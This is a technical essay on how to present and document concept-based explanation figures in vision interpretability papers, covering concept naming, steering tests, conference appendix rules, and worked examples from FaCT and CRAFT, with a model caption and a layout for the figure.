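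Software can propose names for concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect, which compares a concept's activations over many images with CLIP's scores for common English words. CLIP-Dissect suggested "flexible" for a concept they had described as limbs, and "rugby" for one they had described as a man in a sports shirt. These were the best of three suggestions for each concept. Both names are related to the images, but a reader who saw "rugby" contribute to the logit for "volleyball" would get a strange idea of the network's reasoning.

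Naming a concept can also imply that the network has an ability it may lack. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door". Simple classifiers trained on a network's activations recognised all five less reliably than the scene classifier recognised bathrooms. This casts doubt on the idea that the network recognises a bathroom by first detecting the bathtub.

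Steering tests a name by changing the concept instead of looking for images that contain it. Ferrando and colleagues used models that combine an image encoder with a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white picture and added the direction $d_k$ of one SAE concept to the activations at every position $p$:

$$h_p\leftarrow h_p+\alpha\,d_k .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added direction. The language model was then asked to describe the picture, which was blank, so the content of the description had to come from the added direction or from the language model's own tendencies. Random directions of the same length, and directions belonging to other concepts, gave much worse names, so those tendencies alone can't explain the results.

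Steering can correct a mistake that top images can cause. For one concept, the language model described the top images as a bird on a branch among blossoms. With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. The concept probably responds to branches, and birds happen to sit on them in ImageNet. Ferrando and colleagues looked for the same mistake in the 300 concepts where the two methods' names differed most in how well they matched the activation maps. For 41.7% of these concepts in the InternVL3 model, top images with heatmaps drawn over them led to an animal name, while steering led to a background name.

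That figure comes from concepts selected for disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how common the error is overall. The researchers also removed most of the error with a much simpler remedy. They covered every patch in which the concept was inactive, and the share fell to 6.3%. In deep layers of a transformer, however, a map traced to the pixels would be a safer guide to what to cover.

To compare the names, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from each one and checked whether the pictures activated the concept. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates it more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 is chance:

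| Source of the name | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank picture | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both together | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone produced worse names than top images alone, but combining the two produced the best names. A wrong name from steering may also come from the language model, since larger language models gave better names for the same concepts. Names from top images generally scored higher when steering independently produced similar ones. Agreement between the two methods is therefore useful evidence for a name, and it makes sense to look at more images when they disagree.

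Generated pictures test what activates the concept, and steering tests what the later layers do with it. In the roulette-wheel example, a picture of the wheel would activate the concept strongly, but steering might produce a description of a bus.

An ordinary classifier has no language model to describe what it sees, but its class scores can serve the same purpose. Stevens and colleagues change one SAE concept's amount in a real image from $z_k$ to $z_k'$, rebuild the activations and add back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The result is the original activation vector plus a single change:

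$$h'=h+(z_k'-z_k)\,d_k .$$

The reconstruction error cancels out, so any difference in the output comes from the concept's direction. In the experiments, changing concepts for bird markings shifted the predicted species in the expected way, and suppressing "sand" or "grass" removed that material from a network's labelling of a scene and left the rest in place.

An author who uses this as a test should write down the expected change before running it. If a concept is named "blue plumage", reducing it should shift the model's prediction towards similar species without blue feathers. If reducing it lowers the scores of grey birds as much as those of blue birds, the name is wrong or too narrow, even if the top images all show blue plumage.

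## What the main text should show and what can go in the appendix

A well-documented concept figure takes up a lot of room because it needs a photograph, a map with a scale, other images of the same concept, a control and a test result. Most authors also want to show several concepts. Much of the research on concept pictures appears at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and the computer-vision conference CVPR. All four limit the length of the main text and let authors put other material in an appendix or supplement, which reviewers don't have to read.

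### What the conferences require

| Conference | Pages of main text at submission | Extra page | Do reviewers have to read the appendix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 9, including figures and tables | One after acceptance | No, but they are welcome to |
| ICML 2026 | 8 | One in the final version | No, the choice is entirely theirs |
| ICLR 2026 | 9 | One from the discussion period onwards | No |
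| CVPR 2026 | 8, including figures and tables | None listed | No, but CVPR encourages it |

References and appendices don't count towards these limits. ICLR has kept the same limits and the same rule on appendices for 2027.

ICML is the most explicit about the consequence, which is that anything critical to evaluating the paper has to be in the main body. It also asks reviewers to check whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the empirical claims follow from the results. So the evidence for a claim in a caption, such as that a network relied on wheels, belongs in the eight-page main body.

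Authors have few ways to fix an omission once the reviews are in. NeurIPS accepts new results in a written response but no additional files, so authors can't send a missing control picture. ICML doesn't let authors upload a revised paper during the feedback period. CVPR allows a one-page response and discourages new experimental results in it. Of these four conferences, only ICLR lets authors revise the paper while the discussion is open.

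None of these instructions has a rule specifically for explanation figures, such as how to choose the examples, whether to print a colour scale or which faithfulness test to run. The closest rules are general. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for every figure and warns that plots generated by AI from high-level instructions may contain invented content. Its advice on palettes for colour-blind viewers is in the guidance for talks. More specific advice on concept figures has to come from research papers or from reasoning about what readers need.

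Reviewing guidelines remove one excuse for hiding bad examples. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, and CVPR asks reviewers to count an honest discussion of limitations in the paper's favour. Individual reviewers may not follow this advice, but an author who reports a failure rate is doing what the conferences ask for.

### Hand-picked examples and claims that can fail

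Without a specific rule, many authors have relied on a few convincing pictures. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three evaluated the method only with individual examples that looked reasonable, and one in five evaluated it with users. The review covers all kinds of explanation methods, so the shares may differ for recent papers on visual concepts.

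Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* that interpretability research relies too much on intuition built from individual examples, and that this has sometimes produced misleading conclusions and only the appearance of progress. Their two case studies are saliency maps and the study of single neurons. They accept intuition as a starting point, but want researchers to turn it into a clear hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong.

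"The network looks at the wheel" is hard to prove wrong, because almost any map with some colour near a wheel fits it. A version that could be proved wrong is "covering the marked patches lowers the wheel concept's activation more than covering the same number of random patches." This sentence includes the quantity, the intervention and the comparison, and is short enough for a caption.

Requiring a test for every picture could hurt exploratory work, since a strange map can be worth publishing before anyone knows what it means. The text should present an untested map as an observation that suggests a hypothesis, and the abstract shouldn't list it as a finding about how the network produces its output.

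### What a reader needs to judge the figure

Imagine a figure that shows a school bus with a red patch over the front wheel, the word "wheel" and the number 16%. Without further information, a reader can't tell whether 16% is a share of the logit, of the activations or of the test images. The patch might show where the concept is active or which pixels caused it, and the bus might be a typical example or the best of a thousand. Six pieces of information rule out most of these misreadings:

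| Information | What readers can't tell without it | Basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity in the map and in any number beside it | Whether the concept was merely present or affected the answer | Inferred from the difference between activation and contribution |
| How the author traced it to pixels | Whether the patch marks the cause or only the position of the activation | Inferred from the disagreement between tracing rules |
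| The colour scale | Whether two equally red patches have equal values | Tětková and colleagues recommend a shared scale; printing it is an inference |
| The selection rule for images and concepts | Whether the example is typical | Inferred; random samples in published papers show that it is practical |
| A control | Whether an arbitrary pattern would look just as good | Adebayo and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues use such controls; putting one in the main text is an inference |
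| One faithfulness result for the same model and layer | Whether the map predicts how the model behaves | Leavitt and Morcos ask for falsifiable hypotheses; the rest is an inference |

The first four cost only words, while the control and the faithfulness result require experiments.

The faithfulness result has to come from the same model and layer as the figure because results often don't transfer. Han and colleagues found this between layers, and Kumar and Ahuja found it between networks. A good deletion curve from an earlier paper is therefore weak evidence that a new figure is faithful, even if both papers use the same method. The test also has to fit the claim that the figure is used to support.

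### FaCT's main text and its appendix

FaCT (Parchami-Araghi et al.) is a useful example because it provides more documentation than many papers but still leaves some important information only in the appendix. The main text has eight figures, and the appendix has 13 parts.

The main text derives both of FaCT's sums, from concepts to logit and from pixels to concept. These derivations deserve the space because the exact sums are the paper's main claim, and readers need the derivations to judge it. The main text also includes the concept deletion test, with curves for several layers. It states in one sentence how images were chosen for all the concept pictures, which show the test images that activate each concept most, with their maps and class names.

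That sentence doesn't explain how the authors chose the concepts. For this, the main text differs from figure to figure:

| Figure content | How the main text says the concepts were chosen |
|---|---|
| A school bus explained by concepts from two layers | No rule given |
| Concepts that human part labels miss | No rule given |
| Consistent and inconsistent concepts | At random from several ranges of the C²-score |
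| Concepts of different sizes | No rule given |
| Concepts that users understood better with maps | The four with the largest rise in rating |
| A basketball photograph that the network classified as volleyball | Details in the appendix |

The third and fifth rows show that a rule can be stated briefly. "Randomly sampled" takes two words, and stating that the four concepts had the largest rise warns readers not to expect the same gain elsewhere. A few examples are enough to show that human part labels miss some concepts, so not every figure needs a random sample.

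The basketball figure needs its selection rule in the main text more than the other figures do, because it explains a mistake. It shows four concepts that contributed to both logits and two that contributed to only one. A reader can't tell from the main text whether these six were the largest contributors or just the easiest to recognise. If larger contributors are missing, the figure may give the wrong reason for the error. A clause in the caption would settle this, but the authors explain their selection only in the appendix.

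Another problem is that the main text identifies the maps in the same figure by an equation number, which readers must look up to learn that the maps show activation. The numbers in the figure, however, are contributions to the two logits. A concept has only one activation map for a photograph but a separate contribution map for each class, so the basketball figure can't show whether the "volleyball" and "basketball" logits depended on different parts of the same concept. The appendix derives the contribution map and notes that it looked the same as the activation map in the experiments. This observation justifies using one map for both classes, so it belongs in the main text, in a sentence such as "Maps show activation; contribution maps looked the same in our experiments (Appendix H)."

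Readers also need to know how much of the model's decision a figure shows. The caption of the school bus figure gives the yellow concept's share of the logit, which is small. The appendix plots how many concepts it takes to cover 80% of the positive contributions in an image. Printing that number next to the school bus would show readers how many concepts the figure leaves out.

The main text also compares the consistency of FaCT's concepts with earlier methods, including CRAFT. According to the appendix, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran CRAFT on an ordinary ResNet-50 and FaCT on a B-cos version, and used enlarged activation maps for CRAFT. The C²-score depends on the map, so part of the difference in scores may come from the network or the map rather than the concepts. The comparison with single channels avoids the network difference, since those channels also come from a B-cos network.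 One line under the plot would be enough to state which networks were used and that CRAFT's maps were enlarged.

The limitations also have their own appendix, and none appear in the discussion that closes the main text. That discussion describes the contribution scores as revealing each concept's exact impact on the classification. But a contribution can differ from the drop in output when the input is removed, as the example of a single B-cos unit showed. A reviewer who stops at the references will see the strong claim but not the limitations.

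### CRAFT's figures

Fel and colleagues' paper on CRAFT relies more on striking individual cases. Its opening figure shows the astronaut that a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel, with an ordinary heatmap for comparison and maps for the two most influential concepts. The example works well because the mistake is surprising and the concepts offer an explanation that the heatmap doesn't. But readers can't infer from one photograph how often CRAFT explains a mistake this clearly.

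Another figure, for the class "chain saw", gives readers more to judge it by. Its caption says that importance is measured with Sobol indices, that the maps are made with Grad-CAM, and that the crops are those with the largest amounts of each concept. It also describes the concepts only as what they seem to be. It doesn't give a colour scale for the maps.

CRAFT explains its maps better, because its caption describes in words how they were made, while FaCT's text gives an equation number. But FaCT also shows random samples of concepts, so readers see some of the bad ones.

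Naming the tracing method beside the figure would also help later researchers, because "CRAFT map" can refer to two kinds of map. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe enlarged concept amounts as the original CRAFT paper's way of making maps, although the chain saw figure was made with Grad-CAM.

### One clear case or a representative sample

Some authors will object, with good reason, that a main figure is meant to illustrate an idea and that a clear case does this best. A puzzling example makes it harder for readers to learn how to read a concept map. A random concept may respond to something too vague to name, which wastes scarce space. One example is also enough to prove that something can happen. The watermark filter that Achtibat and colleagues found shows that a network can use a watermark as evidence, even if such filters are rare.

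The opposing argument is that readers generalise from what they see. A paper usually claims that its concepts in general are interpretable. Five hand-picked concepts can't support that claim, but five random ones that are all clear are much better evidence. If only 55% of all concepts were clear, five random ones would all be clear about 5% of the time. If 20 random concepts were all clear, the same reasoning would rule out any share much below 86%.

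The choice of figure should depend on the claim. A hand-picked example is enough to show that something can happen, if the caption says it was hand-picked. A claim about the method or the network in general needs a random sample. Authors who want to make both kinds of claim can open with the hand-picked example, put 20 random concepts in the appendix and report the count in the main text, for example "two raters agreed on a name for 13 of 20 random concepts." This combination is an inference from the two arguments, but published papers come close to it.

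Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, for instance, open with the school bus and show random concepts later. They drew these concepts from separate ranges of the C²-score, so the pictures alone would make the rare ranges look more common than they are. The other half of the figure plots the percentage of concepts in each range. With both halves, a reader can estimate how many concepts look as good as "helmet" and how many look as bad as the worst examples.

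### What can move to the appendix

NeurIPS lists proofs and experimental details as material for the appendix, and CVPR lists proofs, videos, additional figures and more detailed analysis. The table applies these lists to concept figures. Its last column is an inference from what readers need.

| Appendix | What stays in the main text |
|---|---|
| Full derivation of the map | The formula for the quantity and the assumptions that make it exact |
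| More sample concepts and images | The selection rule and the count of good and bad ones |
| Settings for training the SAE and tracing the maps | The model, the layer, the number of concepts and the baseline |
| A gallery of failures | The failure rate and one typical failure |
| Further faithfulness tests | The test that fits the main claim, with its sample size |

FaCT's training settings are a good example of details that belong in the appendix. The main text gives 8, 16 or 32 as the number of concepts that can be active at each position. The appendix adds that one early layer of the transformer needed 64, because smaller numbers gave low accuracy. Someone repeating the work needs to know this, but it doesn't change how a reader should interpret the school bus example.

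A failure gallery in the appendix is only useful if readers know it exists. CVPR says papers should ideally indicate when to consult the supplement, and it asks reviewers to open the supplement only if they think it will help them. A sentence such as "The map missed the object in 18 of 100 random images (Appendix C)" gives readers the result and a place to check it, while "See the appendix" at the end of a section gives them little reason to look.

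CVPR also bans results from an improved version of the method in the supplementary material, so an author who trains a better SAE after the paper deadline can't use it for the gallery.

Interactive websites are a natural way to show thousands of concepts, but they can't always replace the appendix. CVPR doesn't allow links that add content to the submission. ICLR accepts a link to a demonstration if it is completely anonymous and the website doesn't track visitors. ICLR also recommends a paragraph on reproducibility, which doesn't count towards the page limit. This paragraph can only point to details elsewhere, so it's a good place to say where to find the plotting code and the script that chose the examples.

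Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) propose a standard format for some of this documentation in *Saliency Cards*. A card is a short profile of one saliency method, with ten attributes in three groups:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| How the method works | Whether it gives the same map each time, how much it depends on its settings, which models it suits, how much computation it needs, and how easily people can understand what its values mean |
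| What changes the map | Changes to the input, to the labels and to the model |
| How people perceive the map | Whether it marks more than necessary, and whether its visible pattern reflects the actual importance values |

In interviews with nine people, including radiologists and computational biologists, the researchers found that the cards gave users a vocabulary for discussing methods and choosing between them. Nine interviews are too few to show that the cards lead to better choices, but the format is clearly useful in practice because an empty field shows that nobody has reported a test.

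The card format would need two additions for concept pictures. A card describes a method in general, so it doesn't record the layer, colour scale or selection rule used for a particular figure. It also covers only the step that produces the map, but a concept figure also depends on how the author found the concept and scored its contribution. A reasonable solution is to put a card for the tracing method in the appendix, add a few lines about the concepts, and put the details of each figure in its caption.

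### A weak caption and a better one

Suppose an author has a figure of a school bus with a map for one SAE concept. The network, the concept and all the numbers are invented. A weak caption might read:

> Our method reveals why the network recognises a school bus. The model focuses on the wheel concept (16%). Red regions are the most important.

This caption sounds informative but leaves out all six pieces of information. It also claims to give the reason for the decision, although a concept that accounts for 16% of something can't be the whole reason. A better caption for the same concept would be:

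> This figure shows concept 212, which we call "wheel", in the third stage of a ResNet-50. We drew the photograph at random from the correctly classified school buses and chose the concept whose removal lowers the "school bus" logit most, from 9.0 to 7.6. Red patches raised the concept's activation and blue patches lowered it, according to integrated gradients with a grey image as the baseline. All maps share one scale, from −0.3 to 0.3. The control is the concept that the same rule selects from an SAE with shuffled weights. At the bottom are the three test images with the highest activation, then three random ones from the 1,240 that activate the concept. Inserting patches in the map's order restores half the activation with 8% of the picture, compared with 35% in random order (average of 500 images).

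The revised caption replaces the 16% with a measured drop of 1.4 from a logit of 9.0, which readers can interpret without knowing an attribution rule. It replaces "focuses on" with a statement about which patches changed the activation. It also gives separate evidence for the two links. The logit drop is evidence that the network used the concept, and the insertion test is evidence that the marked patches are enough to activate it.

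Even the better caption does not support every claim. Showing which wheel mattered for "school bus" would require a contribution map, and showing that the concept depends on the marked patches would require a deletion test. The name "wheel" is based on only six example images, so the author should present it as a label, not a finding.

Both results could also have counted against the author's claim. The random order might have restored the activation just as quickly, or the control map might have looked equally convincing. Leavitt and Morcos ask researchers to take this kind of risk.

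### A half-page layout

The better figure fits on half a page. If the text area is 14 cm wide and 23 cm high, the figure and its caption can take up 11.5 cm of height.

| Part | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | The untouched photograph, the concept map with a colour bar, the control map on the same scale, and the insertion curve with the curve for random order | Four panels, each 3.3 cm wide |
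| Bottom row | Three images with the highest activation and three random ones, with the activation printed under each | Six pictures, each 2.1 cm wide |
| Caption | About 140 words | Nine or ten lines, or just under 4 cm |

The panels and the caption take up a little over 9 cm, so about 2 cm remain for labels and gaps. In an eight-page paper, the whole figure uses about 6% of the space.

At this size, the map should show patches instead of single pixels. If the author adds up the attributions within each patch of a 14 by 14 grid, the patches are 2.4 mm wide in the top row and easy to see. In the smaller pictures, a thin outline around the strongest patches hides less of the photograph than colour would.

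### What to cut first

The order below for cutting parts of a figure is an inference from how much space each part takes and how much harder the figure would be to judge without that part. No conference prescribes an order.

1. Maps from competing methods, unless the paper claims to improve on them.
2. Additional concepts that illustrate the same point. Two well-documented concepts are more useful than six with only a name and a patch of colour.
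3. The insertion curve, because the caption already gives its main result. The full curve can go in the appendix.
4. Some of the example images. It is better to keep two top images and two random ones than to drop the random ones altogether.
5. The control picture, if a sentence can report the comparison with a number and refer to the picture in the appendix.

The quantity, the tracing method, the scale and the selection rules should be the last things cut from the main text, because the picture is hard to interpret without them. In the better caption they take fewer than 90 words, or about 2 cm of the page. The faithfulness result should stay as long as the paper claims to show how the network works. If there is no room for it, or the authors haven't run the test, they can still print the picture, but they should describe it as an illustration of the method's output and not as evidence of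 what the network used.
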